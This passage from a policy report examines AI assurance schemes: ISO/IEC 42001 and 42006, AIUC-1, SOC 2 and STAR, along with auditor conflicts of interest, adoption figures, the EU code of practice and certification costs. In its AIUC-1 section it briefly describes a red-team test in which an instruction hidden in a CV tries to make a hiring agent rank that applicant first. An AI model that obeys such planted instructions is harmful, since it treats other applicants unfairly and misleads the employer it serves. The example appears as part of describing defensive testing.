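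Suppose health, finance and retail each send the vendor 80 questions, 60 of them covering the same facts. The vendor now answers 240 questions. With a common core, it would answer the 60 shared questions once and 20 more for each industry, or 120 in total. Those savings depend on every industry accepting the shared answers, and the number of competing lists is growing. BizTech's *Financial Services Works Toward Common AI Controls for Streamlined Compliance* (2025) describes another set of common controls that financial firms are drafting with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Red Hat. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes mappings between its matrix and the AI Act, NIST's framework and AIUC's standard. A mapping shows a vendor where it might be able to reuse an answer, but a bank can still insist on its own form.

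## What AI certificates test, and how far the auditors can be trusted

A bank is more likely to stop using its own form if someone independent has checked the vendor's answers. Vendors can now offer several kinds of AI certificate and audit report as proof. These cover different things, and the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification, step by step

If the hiring vendor wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it first decides on the scope. The certificate could cover the whole company or only the team that builds the ranking tool, leaving out a newer product such as an agent that interviews applicants. A buyer who doesn't read the scope may assume the certificate covers both products.

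The vendor then sets up its management system. It writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and compares its controls with the 38 in the standard's reference list. In a statement of applicability, it records which controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The vendor must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

In the first audit, the certifier's auditors mainly review documents, including the policy, the assessments and the statement of applicability, to judge whether the vendor is ready for the next stage. They might notice, for example, that the vendor has no procedure for assessing a retrained model.

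In the second audit, which covers implementation, the auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the vendor does what its documents describe. If the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every release, the auditors might pick three of the past year's 12 releases and ask for the reports. If the vendor skipped the test for one release, a random sample of three has a one in four chance of including that release. The vendor must correct any major failure before it can get the certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant it.

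The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a firm manages AI, not how its product behaves. If a vendor's bias test shows a gap between applicants with domestic and foreign degrees, the auditors check that the vendor followed its own procedure for handling the result, but they do not decide whether the gap is acceptable. The certificate is still of some use to a buyer, because a vendor that had never considered bias would struggle to pass.

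The reference list has controls on the information that users receive and on event logs, which the company must keep at least while the system is in use, but it has no separate control for human oversight. An auditor therefore examines oversight mainly through the company's own rules for responsible use.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for certifiers. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

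One year is not long for someone who has to judge whether a vendor's risk assessment makes sense. Experienced AI auditors are also scarce, so for up to two years after the year of publication, the rules let a team leader qualify with three information-security audits instead of three AI audits.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach a public course if the material is generic, but it may not recommend a specific solution to a client or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It also may not outsource certification work. That rule would have barred the certifier of the Ali Enterprises factory from relying on a local subcontractor's inspection.

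Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the system properly without this material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. The certifier makes this decision itself, even though it earns its fee by going ahead with the audit.

Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer can ask the vendor for that document and see which controls the vendor left out. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so the vendor may not use it as a quality mark on its hiring tool.

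A certifier has to follow these rules only if an accreditation body holds it to them. In September 2025 Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB had already accredited Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs. Buyers should check that a certifier is accredited, because unaccredited firms can also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

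### AIUC-1 and tests on the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) explains that AIUC tests how the agent behaves under attack and whether it invents facts, leaks data or uses its tools unsafely. For a hiring agent, a tester might hide an instruction in a CV to rank that applicant first, then see whether the agent obeys. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would instead check whether the vendor has a procedure for finding such attacks.

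AIUC-1 also keeps up with changes better. Every quarter, AIUC revises the standard and repeats the technical tests, while the vendor's controls are audited yearly. A vendor with monthly updates would release about three versions between tests, compared with 12 if the tests were yearly.

The scheme's weakness is that AIUC has so many roles in it. According to Sigman, who works for Schellman, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, helps the vendor fix them, and runs the technical tests. An auditor then examines the evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 would not let a certifier help its own client in this way.

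AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a claim.

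That incentive covers only losses that lead to a claim. A customer will probably file a claim if a hiring agent deletes its database, but if the agent rejects 50 good applicants, they may never find out that they were treated unfairly, and AIUC then loses nothing. The insurance therefore gives AIUC a stronger reason to test for obvious failures than for unfair treatment that nobody notices.

Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which of its products count as agents and which one to certify. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. Vendors can pass some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

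### SOC 2 and its pairing with AIUC-1

In August 2026, SOC 2 had no criteria specific to AI. An accountant who examined the hiring vendor would look at who could open applicants' files and who approved changes to the software. If the vendor had added processing integrity to the scope, the accountant could also check that the software processed every application completely. A vendor could include its own AI controls, such as a yearly bias test, but the criteria did not require them.

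The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the October draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies can adopt them earlier.

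The new AI material consists of "points of focus", which help companies and auditors interpret a criterion. Under the existing framework, a company can meet a criterion without addressing all of its points of focus. If that stays the same, two vendors with SOC 2 reports in 2028 could still differ greatly in what an accountant has checked about their AI.

In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a SOC 2 report describes a company's system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). This could matter as much to buyers, who have to rely on the description to learn whether the report covers the vendor's AI at all. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session for companies and auditors, lists the description, bias, explainability and the audit team's skills among the areas where AI may already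 be relevant.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company with AIUC-1 certification of its AI agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Buyers get evidence on both the company and the agent, but they still have to check that the examination and the certification cover the same product.

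Accountants need a licence, which a state board can take away, and other accountants periodically review their firms' work. AIUC is not subject to this kind of professional discipline. In the pairing, that discipline covers only the SOC 2 half, and AIUC keeps its several roles in the other half.

### The STAR register

STAR for AI adds AI to the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of cloud companies' security documents. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire based on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The second level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies on the register could also display an AIUC-1 mark.

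A public register is valuable because anyone can read the answers, and a competitor or former employee may recognise a false one. Only the bank sees a questionnaire sent to it privately. But first-level entries are self-reported, and the second level has the same limits as ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers should not treat several marks on one listing as independent, because the certificates can rest on much the same documents. The alliance also contributes to AIUC-1, so its listing of that mark is not an independent endorsement.

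The table compares what each scheme checks.

| Scheme | Transparency | Human oversight | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company works out what users need to know and tells them | Whether it follows its own rules for responsible use | Whether it keeps event logs while the system is in use |
| AIUC-1 | Whether users learn that they are dealing with AI | Whether people review flagged outputs and approve important changes | Whether the company logs what the agent does |
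| SOC 2, before revision | Whether the company describes its system fairly | Nothing specific to AI | Whether security records exist and who can reach them |
| STAR for AI | Public answers to a common questionnaire | The company's answers, plus the ISO/IEC 42001 audit at the second level | The same |

No scheme in the table requires companies to test their reviewers with planted errors. AIUC's testers attack the agent but don't test the recruiter who supervises it. An employer could buy from a vendor with all four credentials and still not know whether its own recruiters would notice a bad ranking.

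### When the audited firm pays

An auditor's client is usually the company under audit. Suppose the auditor earns €20,000 a year from the hiring vendor and expects to keep the work for six years. Failing the vendor would put €120,000 at risk. Passing it wrongly costs the auditor money only if somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 2 per cent and the damage would be €1 million, the expected cost is €20,000, so an auditor who cared only about money would pass the vendor.

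Most auditors also care about doing honest work, and few would knowingly sign a false report. The pressure is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to ask for a fourth test report or accept an explanation for a missing one. Vendors can also choose an auditor known for being quick and lenient.

Whether an auditor hired by the vendor counts as a third party depends on the definition. ISO classes certification as a third-party activity even when the client pays. *Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" only if it has none. By that definition, a certifier hired by the vendor is a second party. The paper acknowledges that people often call both kinds of audit independent, so a buyer who reads "independent audit" should ask who paid for it.

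Financial auditing has had the same problem for longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) argues that the market for SOC 2 reports is repeating Andersen's mistakes. RISCPoint works in that market and would benefit if customers distrusted its rivals, so its warning needs independent support.

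### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 of these plants.

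The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

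The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. But the difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firm's reports under the two systems, so the firms evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly and did so when they had an incentive to.

The results probably apply best to AI controls that a second auditor can recheck, such as complete logs. They may apply less well to judgements that human oversight was "appropriate", on which two honest auditors might disagree. Gujarat also had a legal emissions limit and a regulator that could close a plant, whereas most AI certificates are voluntary.

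### Allegations of fabricated audits

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sold automated help with SOC 2 and other compliance work, of faking much of that work. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company fabricated evidence of controls and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that just signed the reports. According to Analytics Drift, the writer also claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8 per cent identical, including their grammatical mistakes.

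Delve disputed the allegations and said the similarities came from standard industry templates, according to 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers still announced that they were moving to competitors.

Similar wording proves little by itself, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard language and companies that use the same software may have similar controls. An auditor who tested nearly 500 companies should have found different problems at some of them, so identical findings would be much harder to explain. The more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, which would mean that nobody had independently examined the evidence.

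Even if all the allegations are false, the episode shows how little a customer can learn from one report. A fabricated report on the hiring vendor could look normal. Only someone with hundreds of reports to compare would see the pattern, and companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence. An accreditation body or professional association could routinely use software to compare them, but the findings and test results are more informative than the overall similarity.

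### When weak firms want the certificate most

A certificate's value also depends on who applies. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI vendors, 20 per cent are deficient. Auditors pass 95 per cent of sound vendors and 40 per cent of deficient ones. If every vendor applies, 760 sound vendors and 80 deficient ones get a certificate. Even with this lenient audit, choosing a certified vendor roughly halves a buyer's risk of getting a deficient one, from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

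The result changes if some kinds of vendor are keener to apply than others. In the second and third rows below, 60 per cent of vendors in the keener group apply, compared with 20 per cent in the other.

| Who applies | Sound vendors certified | Deficient vendors certified | Deficient share of certified vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 760 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Deficient vendors three times as often | 152 | 48 | 24% |
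| Sound vendors three times as often | 456 | 16 | 3.4% |

In the second row, a buyer who insists on a certificate is more likely to get a deficient vendor than one who picks at random. Of the 800 vendors without a certificate, 152 (19 per cent) are deficient. The auditors are equally strict in all three rows. With these pass rates, certified vendors are more likely to be deficient than uncertified ones once deficient vendors apply more than about 2.4 times as often as sound ones.

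Better auditing can make up for this. If auditors passed only 10 per cent of deficient vendors, 12 of the 164 certified vendors in the second row (7 per cent) would be deficient.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found something close to the second row. It studied websites that paid TRUSTe for certification and displayed its privacy seal. Edelman checked more than half a million sites popular with an internet provider's customers against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without TRUSTe certification.

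TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for somewhat different things, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still get a bad SiteAdvisor rating. But visitors were likely to take the seal as a general sign of honesty, and as such it was misleading. Sites with doubtful reputations had more to gain from a seal than famous shops did.

Edelman found that sites with a stricter seal, from an American business organisation called the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The bureau's requirements, including a minimum time in business, probably deterred dishonest operators. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews of certified sites, and TRUSTe settled the case.

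AI certificates could attract either careful or careless vendors. Careful vendors already have most of the documents, so an audit costs them less, but careless vendors may have more to gain if they have lost sales because buyers doubted them. A scheme can discourage careless vendors by requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as a year of logs or raw test results, rather than policies that a consultant can write in a week.

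### Qualifications and accreditation

The British government estimated that 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and were worth about £1 billion to the economy. Its roadmap described the quality of their services as unclear. Some professional certificates for AI auditors existed, but no accredited organisation issued them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three remedies: qualifications for individual auditors, certificates for methods such as bias audits, and accreditation for audit firms. It chose to start with qualifications because it judged that the market was not ready for the other two. Too few standards existed for accreditors to use, and certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. The department also thought a compulsory register of auditors would be premature.

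A group of organisations is now working on the plan by preparing a voluntary code of ethics, listing the skills auditors need and mapping the information auditors should be able to see, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on qualifications, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

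Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but they did not agree on how much of each auditors need. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, because auditing a bank's AI requires different knowledge from auditing a social network's. They also warn that accreditation and certification would not solve every problem.

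Qualifications help auditors who would otherwise miss a fault, but not those with a reason to ignore it. Andersen employed qualified accountants, and the Gujarat auditors became more accurate without any retraining that would explain the change. Skill probably matters more in AI, where the right test is often less obvious than it is for chimney emissions.

Accreditation goes a little further, because an accreditor can examine how an audit firm handles conflicts of interest and can suspend the firm. For the most advanced models, interface, a European think tank, proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit independent evaluators. Developers would have to use one unless they could not find anybody qualified within four weeks. This would prevent a developer from avoiding an audit indefinitely by blaming a shortage of auditors.

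### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under the British plan, auditors would be better qualified, but vendors would still choose and pay them. This arrangement is a particular problem for small assessors, because one AI company can provide much of their income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* identifies this dependence as a source of conflicts of interest.

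A scheme for hiring tools could copy Gujarat. If 300 vendors each paid €20,000 a year into a pool, it would hold €6 million. The scheme's owner could spend €5.4 million on 300 audits at €18,000 each, and the rest on surprise re-checks of 60 vendors, or one in five, at €10,000 each. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of a false pass from €20,000 to €200,000, more than the €120,000 the auditor hoped to earn from the client.

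Assigning auditors at random has practical problems. An auditor who knows medical imaging may know nothing about hiring, so the draw should include only firms with the right expertise. Vendors will also want to exclude firms that advise their competitors. These problems are manageable, but a voluntary scheme has a harder one, because a vendor who dislikes the draw can buy a different certificate. Vendors are likely to accept random assignment only if a regulator or a group of large buyers refuses other certificates.

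Disclosure is cheaper and needs no new institution. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital-rights group, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also recommends matching an auditor's independence to the purpose of the audit. A vendor looking for faults before a release may learn most from an adviser who works closely with its engineers. To persuade a doubtful buyer, the vendor needs an auditor with less to lose from reporting bad results.

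An auditor's independence does not help if the audit tests the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of audits could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law requires an independent bias audit that compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so an honest auditor could follow it exactly and never check how a tool treats foreign degrees.

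### Who gains from stricter rules for auditors

Many of the people who explain AI audits, or call for better ones, also sell them. Schellman, for example, was the first ANAB-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first approved auditor for AIUC-1, and Sigman's guide to AIUC-1 recommends getting both certificates. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, which would favour firms that already have them.

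Others have similar interests. The AICPA represents the accountants who would carry out the new joint examinations. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its approval as an AIUC-1 assessor in November. BCS, which offers professional certification, called for a register of AI auditors before it took charge of the British work on qualifications.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, many of which hold up. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and submit their work to independent review. Desai also argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator also helped design the controls. That concern would apply to AIUC, which helps vendors close gaps before it tests them. Desai still calls the pairing of AIUC-1 with SOC 2 a promising step.

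Stricter rules can also keep small auditors out of the market. If accreditation cost €200,000, an assessor that audited ten small vendors a year would have to add €4,000 to each bill to recover the cost over five years. A large firm with 200 clients a year would add €200. Desai accepts that audits must remain affordable for smaller AI developers, and the same concern applies to small auditors. A scheme could let them qualify for one kind of system at a time, such as hiring tools, and check more of their audits in the first year.

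## Who adopts voluntary AI baselines, and why

Most companies can lawfully ignore voluntary AI baselines, and better auditors make no difference to a vendor that never applies for a certificate. Records of who has adopted the baselines are patchy. Adoption is easiest to track for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI because the European Commission publishes the names of the companies that sign.

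### Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The number of organisations that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is uncertain. In October 2026 Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, announced its own certificate and put the worldwide total at fewer than 400. Its release, *Among the Giants* (2026), gives no source for this figure. The company had a reason to prefer a low one, since the release advertises its place in an "elite tier" of early adopters.

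The best check on Aventra's figure is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates from accredited certifiers. According to *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement from Global ACI, the new world association of accreditation bodies, the latest edition covers ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. The announcement concentrates on the largest standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, which has 1.6 million certificates, so it does not show whether Aventra's figure is right. The survey only counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025, so it leaves out companies certified since then.

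A low total is plausible. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes the evidence of adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. As recently as the summer of 2026, the technology group Dynascale was believed to be the first company certified on the Isle of Man, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). But a Malaysian company's estimate could easily miss certificates in China, which has about a third of the world's certificates for information security.

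That older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, had 96,709 certificates in the 2024 survey, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*. If Aventra's figure is right, the AI standard has about 0.4 per cent as many. A fairer comparison is at a similar age. ISO/IEC 27001 came out in October 2005, and ISO counted 5,797 certificates at the end of 2006. It had a head start, because companies could convert certificates they already held under its British predecessor. But the AI standard is almost three years old and would still need more than 14 times Aventra's figure to match that total, so it is probably spreading more slowly.

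Growth rates need similar care. The number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates appeared to double from 47,291 between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Workplace safety certificates appeared to almost triple over the same year, which is hard to believe for such an established standard. More complete reporting is a likelier explanation than a surge in certification. Mesopartner found an earlier oddity in the survey's energy management figures: the number of certified companies rose slightly in 2019, while the number of certified sites fell by 10.8 per cent. A sudden jump in AI certificates next year could therefore be due as much to changes in reporting as to more companies getting certified.

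### Who holds certificates, and who only approves of them

Company announcements give some idea of which industries moved first. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate, covering four AI services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Later announcements came from the investor services firm IQ-EQ (2025) and the accounting firm Grant Thornton Austria, in *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026). KPMG Canada said certification gave it first-hand experience it could use to support clients, so for an advisory firm the certificate is partly a sales tool.

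All of these companies sell technology or professional services to other businesses. Announcements exaggerate this pattern because companies that sell to businesses have more reason to publicise a certificate. The announcements are also too scattered to be used to rank countries. Certificates for the security standard are a rough guide. Information technology is the largest industry for that standard, and China had 33,359 certificates in 2024, compared with 4,260 in the United States.

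Far more companies use AI than hold any certificate. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, reports that 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. That is about 300,000 businesses with ten or more employees. Most of them use other companies' software and would gain little from certifying their own management systems.

AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, has few known holders. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its American firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain it, for an agent-based platform that had gone through more than 900 technical tests. The announcement names four other holders: Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which sell AI for customer service, legal work, programming and building apps. It also mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies, who help shape the standard. Their employers may buy certified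 products, but membership does not mean that an employer has certified anything.

Nobody can count the users of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by certificate, because NIST doesn't issue any for it. A vendor can therefore claim to follow the framework after reading only a summary. The framework's influence is easier to see in other documents. The health council's guide builds on it, Texas law refers to NIST's companion profile, and AIUC-1 draws on it. A hospital may therefore follow parts of the framework without having read it.

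Surveys of executives may help a certifier estimate its market, but they are no substitute for a count of certificates. An executive can worry about AI, or favour good governance, without being willing to pay an auditor. KPMG Canada reported that 82 per cent of Canadian business leaders had paused or slowed parts of their AI plans over concerns about data security, privacy and risk. BSI, which is the British standards body and also sells certification, polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries for *Trust in AI* (2025).

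### The EU code of practice

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the few developers of the most advanced models. The AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code, so signing mainly changes how they prove that they comply. The table summarises the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

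| | Company that signs | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Shows that it follows the code | Shows by other means that it meets the law |
| Commission's focus | Whether the company keeps to the code | Whether the company's own measures are adequate |
| Requests for information | Fewer, because the Commission knows what to expect | Possibly more, including requests for access to test models |
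| Freedom to leave | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their measures with it and explain the gaps, so a developer that refuses to sign may still assess its measures against the code. A developer can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the rest.

Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). If Kaplan was right about the scope, Meta could avoid the extra measures and still comply with the law, but it would face closer attention from the Commission. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Euronews reported on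 1 August that the first list of signatories had about 26 names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on it.

In April 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names, not counting xAI. By September it had 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight small organisations were gone, and AI Studio Delta was new. The Commission does not explain the changes on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have tidied its list, since none of them was a well-known model developer. Meta and the Chinese developers were still missing, and xAI had still signed only one chapter.

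The drop from 28 to 21 matters less than it seems to, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all stayed, and a signature from any of them affects many more products than one from a firm with a single little-used model. It is useful for the hiring vendor to know whether the maker of its own model has signed the transparency chapter, which xAI has not. xAI had one of the two lowest scores in the 2025 transparency index, so the chapter it declined might have required the biggest changes.

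The companies that signed may have been those with the least to change. If signatories later publish better documents than other developers, the difference cannot be credited entirely to the code. A signature is also only a promise, and it is not evidence that anyone has checked whether the company keeps it.

### Buyers, governments, insurers and expected law

The Cloud Security Alliance attributes growing demand for ISO/IEC 42001 to new AI regulation and to Microsoft's decision to add AI to the tenth version of its security and privacy programme for suppliers. A buyer as large as Microsoft can reach many vendors by changing one document. The alliance benefits from this demand because its own register uses the certificate, but its explanation fits what happened with payment cards and the British wealth manager's partners.

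Suppliers also adopt baselines in the hope that customers will ask them fewer questions. Aventra claims that its certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" reviews that take months. This is good evidence of the company's motive, but it does not show that customers skip the reviews. A bank under ESMA's guidelines would still have to check that the certificate covers the right product, and a careful employer would want to see the hiring tool's error rates.

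Governments have mostly used their purchasing power to ask for documents. Members of the GovAI Coalition ask vendors to fill in its FactSheet. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to request basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, when they buy large language models. Neither policy requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Vendors can meet these requests cheaply, which should help uptake, but many of the completed FactSheets were vague.

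Insurance could become a stronger reason to adopt baselines. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A company that loses this cover has a reason to look for a specialist policy, and AIUC offers insurance alongside its certificate. So far there is more evidence of insurers' interest than of any effect on adoption. In its announcement, KPMG presents certification as a way to hold its own technology to a high standard, and mentions insurance only when describing AIUC's business.

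An expected law can first encourage companies to adopt a baseline and later discourage them. Some vendors presumably chose ISO/IEC 42001 to prepare for the EU AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that certification covers much of the work of complying with the Act but brings no presumption of conformity. A vendor that mainly wants to satisfy Article 17 now has a better option in EN 18286, and it has less reason to hurry because the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. Some American companies have probably also learned to wait, since Colorado repealed its risk-management requirement.

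### What it costs a small supplier

Reliable prices for ISO/IEC 42001 certification are scarce, and most estimates come from companies that sell certification or help with it. The rules for auditing the security standard are a better guide to how costs vary with company size. Under the 2015 edition of those rules, the starting point for a first audit was five days for a company with up to ten people and 18.5 days for one with about 1,000. At €1,200 a day, a company of ten would pay €600 per employee and a company of 1,000 about €22.

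Preparation usually costs more than the audit. Suppose a ten-person hiring vendor with €1 million in yearly revenue spends 60 working days writing policies, assessing risks and collecting evidence. At €400 a day this comes to €24,000, and a €6,000 audit brings the total to €30,000, or 3 per cent of revenue. A competitor with €100 million in revenue could spend ten times as much, and it would be 0.3 per cent of its revenue. Some of the cost recurs with each surveillance audit and renewal.

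Italian figures are consistent with this advantage for large firms. Companies with any accredited certificate had average revenue of €3.6 million, compared with €0.2 million for those without one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Accredia*. Cost is only one possible reason for the gap. Larger companies are also more likely to have customers who demand certificates, and a certificate may help a company grow.

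A vendor can reduce the expense of certification by combining audits. Dynascale obtained its AI and information-security certificates through a single audit, which is practical because the two standards share a structure. This saves the most for companies that need both certificates anyway. A ten-person vendor with neither may do better to publish its test results and let a customer rerun the tests, if the customer will accept that in place of a certificate.

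Large buyers should consider these costs before they require a certificate. If every employer required one, some small vendors would leave the market, including some whose tools treat applicants more fairly than those of bigger competitors. Buyers could instead require the certificate only above a certain contract value and ask all vendors for the same short list of test results and logs.

### When one vendor's scandal hurts the others

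A scandal at one hiring vendor may make employers suspicious of them all. The industry as a whole then has a reason to raise its standards, but each vendor may still prefer to let the others pay for it.

Suppose an industry has 300 vendors, and a scandal at any one of them costs each vendor an average of €50,000 in lost profit, or €15 million in total. Better controls cost a vendor €40,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of causing a scandal from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A vendor that adopts them saves the industry an average of €75,000 a year, but only €250 of that goes to the vendor itself. Even if the vendor at fault loses another €4 million, the controls save it an average of just €20,250 a year, about half of what they cost, so a vendor that considers only its profit will not adopt them.

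A single customer can make joining profitable. If an employer worth €25,000 a year in profit to a vendor buys only from vendors that meet the baseline, the vendor's gain from joining rises to €45,250. Contract terms are therefore a more dependable reason to join than concern for the industry's reputation.

Companies in a small industry have less incentive to free-ride. If six equal companies shared the same €15 million loss, each would bear €2.5 million, and a company that adopted better controls would save itself €12,500 of the shared damage instead of €250. The leading model developers are closer to this situation than hiring vendors are. This may be one reason so many of them signed the EU code, although the law behind the code is a simpler explanation.

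If employers can tell which vendors meet the baseline, a scandal at an outsider sends customers to the members and encourages other vendors to join. Otherwise, outsiders can free-ride on the members' good reputation, as Lenox warned. A scandal at a member makes the certificate less valuable, because it now links the careful vendors that paid for it to a careless one. Careful vendors should therefore want strict entry requirements and quick expulsions.

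### Employers have less reason to join

Uptake so far suggests that demand from buyers can spread a baseline among companies that sell to large businesses. Where a law already applies, as with the EU code, a voluntary document can attract most of the leading Western developers. Neither pressure does much to improve human oversight at employers that use AI hiring tools.

Shoppers do not ask how a retailer uses AI to select its staff. The retailer can demand a certificate from the AI vendor at little cost, but giving recruiters enough time to review the system's rankings of applicants would add to its wage bill. Applicants could in theory avoid employers with poor oversight, but they seldom know which ones those are, and someone who needs work will usually apply anyway. Voluntary adoption is therefore least likely to provide human oversight, the control that depends most on the employer.

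## What happens when a firm breaks a common baseline

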